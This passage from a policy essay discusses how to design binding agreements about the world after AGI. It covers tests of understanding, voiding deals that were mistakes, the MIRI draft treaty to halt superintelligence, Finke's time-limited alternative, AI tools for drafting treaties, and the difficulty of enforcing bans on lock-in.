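A government could also let people make these deals only if they show that they understand them. Forethought imagines a fairly rigorous test, ideally one that favours good judgement and reflection over impulsiveness. Forethought admits that people would disagree about the standard, as they already do over euthanasia and some kinds of elective surgery.

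A test might stop someone from signing away a fortune by accident, but it wouldn't help a person who understands the terms and is driven to sell by need. It also wouldn't catch moral errors that a whole society shares, because the examiners would share them. An AI assistant could coach a candidate to give the right answers. Whoever sets the test could also use it to exclude people, as officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. And if the parties are great powers, nobody is in a position to examine them.

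Limits on what an agreement can cover are easier to apply to governments. A and B could settle only who owns which resources, leaving each side free to change its mind about how to use them.

However, an owner with complete freedom could use its share to threaten whatever its neighbour cares about most. Forethought therefore also considers restrictions on use, such as a ban on building weapons or causing what others regard as serious harm. These would protect A and B from each other but bring moral judgements, including any mistaken ones, back into the treaty.

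### Voiding a deal that was a mistake from the start

Courts already release people from some contracts, such as those signed under duress or with grossly unfair terms. Poor judgement alone is usually not enough. Forethought proposes broader grounds for deals about the world after AGI. A judge could void a deal if at least one party had seriously misjudged it, given what people could have known when they signed. The parties could also agree in advance to let a future AI model make that decision.

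The judge would have to distinguish bad judgement from bad luck, and whoever lost from the deal would have an incentive to confuse the two. Hindsight makes this harder, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

Even occasional errors by the judge would make a deal much less valuable. In the model of two great powers, if the judge wrongly voids an even split 10% of the time and the winner of the race then takes everything, the deal's value to each side falls from 5,000 units to about 3,400. Refusing to void any deal avoids this loss but leaves deals that were real mistakes in force.

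A bigger problem for A and B is that the judge must still be neutral, and powerful enough to be obeyed, years later. If A has pulled far ahead by then, it may control the company that builds the model, or ignore a ruling against it. A judge also can't restore something the deal has already destroyed, such as a species or a culture.

### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty that makes these choices. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. Their draft would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility.

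The agreement has no end date. A country can withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. This wording is common in arms control treaties, but the consequences of withdrawing are unusual. Before leaving, the country must give up or disable its large AI chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, other countries may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

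A government therefore gains little by leaving in order to race, so this exit weakens the promise much less than an ordinary exit would. But it also protects a government much less if it comes to regret signing. And the terms would be hard to impose on the United States or China, since few countries would dare to strike either of them. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each of the two powers permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make leaving harder, but each side could also use them for extortion.

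The draft agreement gives control over its terms to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can amend the agreement by consensus, so either country can block an amendment. Other countries can make recommendations but have no vote. A technical body can adjust many of the definitions and methods, subject to the council's veto, and all member countries can attend a review conference every three years.

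Scher and colleagues list conditions that might justify lifting the ban, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. But they leave the details open, and nobody has to lift the ban when these conditions are met. Critics object that the draft has no plan for ending the ban. Some add that the restrictions would slow the safety research needed to meet the conditions, since researchers could not study more capable models.

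It is reasonable to leave decisions about when an agreement should end to people who will know more. Finke looked at eight existing treaties or groups of treaties and found none that specifies when success would end it. But people are more likely to want to end a ban on AI than a ban on biological weapons, because AI could also bring large benefits. Finke proposes an agreement that sets a date for choosing the conditions for ending it.

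| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| **Who sets the conditions for relaxing limits** | The Executive Council | A new organisation proposes them and the parties must agree |
| **If the parties can't agree** | The limits stay | The limits end, unless the parties agree to extend them |
| **Notice of withdrawal** | 12 months | 4 months |

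Finke's version prevents a permanent ban that nobody has justified, but a government that wants to race can simply reject every proposed condition and wait. Scher and colleagues' version prevents this, but a government that benefits from the ban can keep it in place just as easily. Which failure is worse depends mostly on how likely unrestricted development is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 10% or more, as Scher and colleagues do, has good reason to prefer limits that continue by default.

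More exact conditions would leave less to negotiation, but interested parties could manipulate them. If the ban ended after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident. If it ended once a particular country had joined a global AI project, that country could prolong it by staying out. An expert council could judge the risk directly, but governments may refuse to hand over the decision. Finke rates progress in safety research and preparedness as the most accurate kind of condition, though harder to verify than a calendar date.

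### Tools for writing better agreements

Short agreements would be more attractive if renewing them took less work. In 2026, Forethought published sketches of AI tools that could help, ordered roughly from most to least feasible today. One near the top would interview between 3 and 300 people, find out where they disagree and keep revising a proposal until most of them can accept it. Tools for confidential monitoring come last, because they would have to be extremely reliable.

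Forethought also describes software that would look for weaknesses in a constitution, company charter or treaty before anyone adopts it. The software would work out what each person can do under the rules and what they stand to gain. It would then predict how people will behave, search for ways to abuse the rules, and suggest safer wording that keeps the drafters' intentions. For example, it might warn that the treaty ending in year 20 will give both sides a reason to start building up in year 15. It might also have pointed out that the Weimar constitution allowed a two-thirds majority to abolish democracy.

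Nobody knows how accurate such predictions would be. Forethought suggests starting with groups that often change their rules, such as open-source software projects, and comparing the predictions with what happens. Accurate predictions there would be only weak evidence that the method works for a treaty between great powers, where the stakes are much higher and such tests are rare. Drafters may also leave a loophole because they intend to use it.

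A tool that finds weaknesses can help people exploit them as well as fix them. Forethought warns that if only a few people have access to charter software, it could help them take over a company or plan a coup. Better coordination in general could help AI companies collude against the rest of society. It could also make people more selfish if automated enforcement replaces the social ties that now reward good behaviour.

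Forethought therefore doesn't want to speed up the development of all these tools equally. It thinks that open group discussion and widely available charter software carry a low risk of misuse, and is more worried about tools that let people cooperate in secret. But it isn't sure which tools are best to build and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. It also argues that people will build most of these tools anyway, so careful developers should get involved early. That is a good reason to influence the tools' design, but a weaker reason to build them sooner.

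### Enforcing a rule against lock-in

Suppose A and B decide that permanent commitments are too dangerous and agree to ban any that last more than 20 years. To enforce the ban, an international body would have to inspect every powerful AI system in the world to check that no government has secretly built an enforcer that it can't switch off. The body would also need enough force to dismantle any it found. With those powers, it could entrench itself more easily than anyone it inspects.

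The ban also needs a duration. A ban that expires after 20 years lets anyone who wants a permanent arrangement prepare in secret and wait, but a ban that never expires is itself a permanent commitment of the kind it forbids. Jefferson's plan for every law to lapse after 19 years had the second problem, because it would have worked only if each generation kept a rule that an earlier one had made.

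MacAskill suggests starting with commitments so short that people might accept them without settling these questions. The leading country could pause AI development for a month and use that time to decide whether to pause for another. Once aligned human-level AI exists, it could invite every country to a one-month convention on how to govern the world afterwards. If a month proved too short, the convention could adopt a temporary constitution for a year. Repeated extensions could add up to a period as long as the long reflection, without anyone committing to thousands of years in advance.

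One reader replied that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could just as well describe a world sliding into lock-in. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a similar path. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Many people would call that a good decision, but it removed the only date on which the members had to decide whether the treaty should continue.

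Short terms prevent lock-in only if people remain as free to refuse later renewals as they were to refuse the first. A government that controls the inspectors and the military robots under a one-year constitution will have a large say in what replaces that constitution. The convention could divide those powers among several countries so that none could extend its rule alone. But those countries might agree to keep the arrangement, and everyone else would need some way to stop them.
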